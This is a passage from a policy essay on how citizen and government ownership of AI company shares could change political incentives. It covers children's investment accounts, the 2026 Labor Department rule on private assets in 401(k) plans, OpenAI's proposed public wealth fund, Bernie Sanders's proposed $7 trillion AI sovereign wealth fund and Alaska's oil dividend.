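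The political effect could be larger than the financial one. These accounts reach families who own no other shares, and Finland's telephone customers seem to have changed their votes over modest holdings they had not sought as investments. The official website also encourages high hopes by showing $1,000 growing to $243,000 by age 55, which assumes that shares gain more than 10% a year. At 4% a year, Zagorsky points out, the child would have less than $9,000. Parents who believe the website's figure might take any threat to share prices more seriously.

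### Private assets in 401(k) plans

President Trump's order of August 2025, "Democratizing Access to Alternative Assets for 401(k) Investors", tightens the tie in a less obvious way. It directed the Department of Labor to make it legally safer for employers to offer funds with private equity, private credit and similar investments. The department proposed the resulting rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), in March and made it final on 8 December.

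Under the final rule, an employer meets its duty of prudence by weighing six factors and making a reasonable judgement. *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026) lists the factors as performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, the benchmark and complexity. The protection also covers default target-date funds, so savers could end up in private assets without choosing them. Almazora also mentions a Bloomberg report that nearly 12,000 of the supportive comments on the proposal may have been fabricated, like the telegrams from Warren, Pennsylvania.

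Most of this change has not happened yet. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Proposal on Alternative Investments in DC Plans Includes Safe Harbor* reports that only 2.9% of the employers surveyed offered any option that included such assets.

Private assets could even reduce a saver's exposure to the largest companies. Suppose a default fund moves 20% of an account out of ordinary shares and into private funds, and a tenth of that money finances data centres. Exposure to the ten companies falls from about 22% to 17%, and the data-centre loans add back 2%, so the total is still lower than before. But the move also changes when savers find out about their losses, because lenders in private credit largely value their own loans. Palladino gives the example of a $25 million loan that BlackRock marked down to zero three months after valuing it in full. Savers won't punish a senator for a loss they can't see, but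 if the losses emerge all at once in a credit crisis, they add to the pressure for a rescue.

Supporters of the order focus on returns. *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* (Antonelli, 2026) argues that savers need not fear these investments and that the rule gives employers clearer legal footing. The Investment Company Institute, whose members sell the funds, says its research found materially higher balances after 40 years when 20% was allocated to private assets.

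Employers who want a capped or equal-weighted default worry that workers will sue if it trails the market. The rule's new protection is not limited to private assets, so it might also protect these employers, even though that was not intended. The rule's six factors do not include concentration, and adding it would be a modest version of Lee's proposal to update the fiduciary standard.

### Giving every citizen a stake

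OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, goes further than children's accounts. It proposes a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in growth from AI. According to the main passage, quoted by Futurism, governments and AI companies would work out how to start the fund. It could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It stopped taking submissions on the paper in June, after more than 400 responses.

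The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed with the Trump administration was one way to start such a fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. One idea was to put the shares into Trump Accounts. The Free Press Journal reported that the two sides had not agreed on final terms, and there seems to be no report of a deal since.

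Bernie Sanders's version is much bigger. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time tax on the largest AI companies of 50% of their stock. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. Every American would initially get a little over $1,000 a year.

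Supporters of public ownership see it as a way to share the gains from AI and have some control over it. Sanders says people must be able to slow AI down, and voting shares would give their representatives a direct way to do it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports on a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making the companies hand over half of their stock.

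Existing shareholders would pay for it because, as the American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, points out, companies would have to issue new shares, which dilutes the old ones. If shareholders in the ten largest companies bore the full $7 trillion, those shares would lose about 29% of their value. The typical saver aged 55 to 64 would lose around $5,000 and get it back in dividends within five years. The median American family, with less than $2,200 in these companies, would lose under $650 and come out ahead in the first year. On these figures, most voters have a financial reason to support a measure that would cut AI share prices more than any safety rule is likely to.

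The fund could also give citizens a new reason to want high valuations. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 to each of 340 million people, more than the typical older saver now has in the ten companies. If AI shares fell by 30%, the yearly payment would fall by about $300 a person, and people notice a smaller cheque more readily than a smaller balance. The 5% stake in OpenAI, at the company's March valuation, would be worth about $124 a person, too little to change many votes.

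A small stake could still affect the government itself. When the talks became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Axios noted that a shareholder would have a vested interest in that decision. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the developers may be looking for insurance against regulation. Sebastian Mallaby suspects that Altman mainly wanted to show investors that Washington was on his side. He told Patterson in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that after the government bought into Intel, the commerce secretary phoned technology executives to ask them to consider the company's chips.

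If the Treasury kept the shares, citizens might have a government with a conflict of interest and receive none of the money. Fortune (2026) reports that income from the government's existing holdings is not earmarked for a specific purpose. Taxing AI companies' profits would raise money for the public without giving the government shares to protect, although the government would still gain from the companies' success.

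Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and they defend it fiercely. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it. But the fund invests around the world, so Alaskans can fight for their dividend without worrying about the share price of any one oil company. An AI fund could copy this by gradually selling its shares in AI companies and buying a broad mix of assets, but it would then lose the shareholder votes that Sanders wants it to use.
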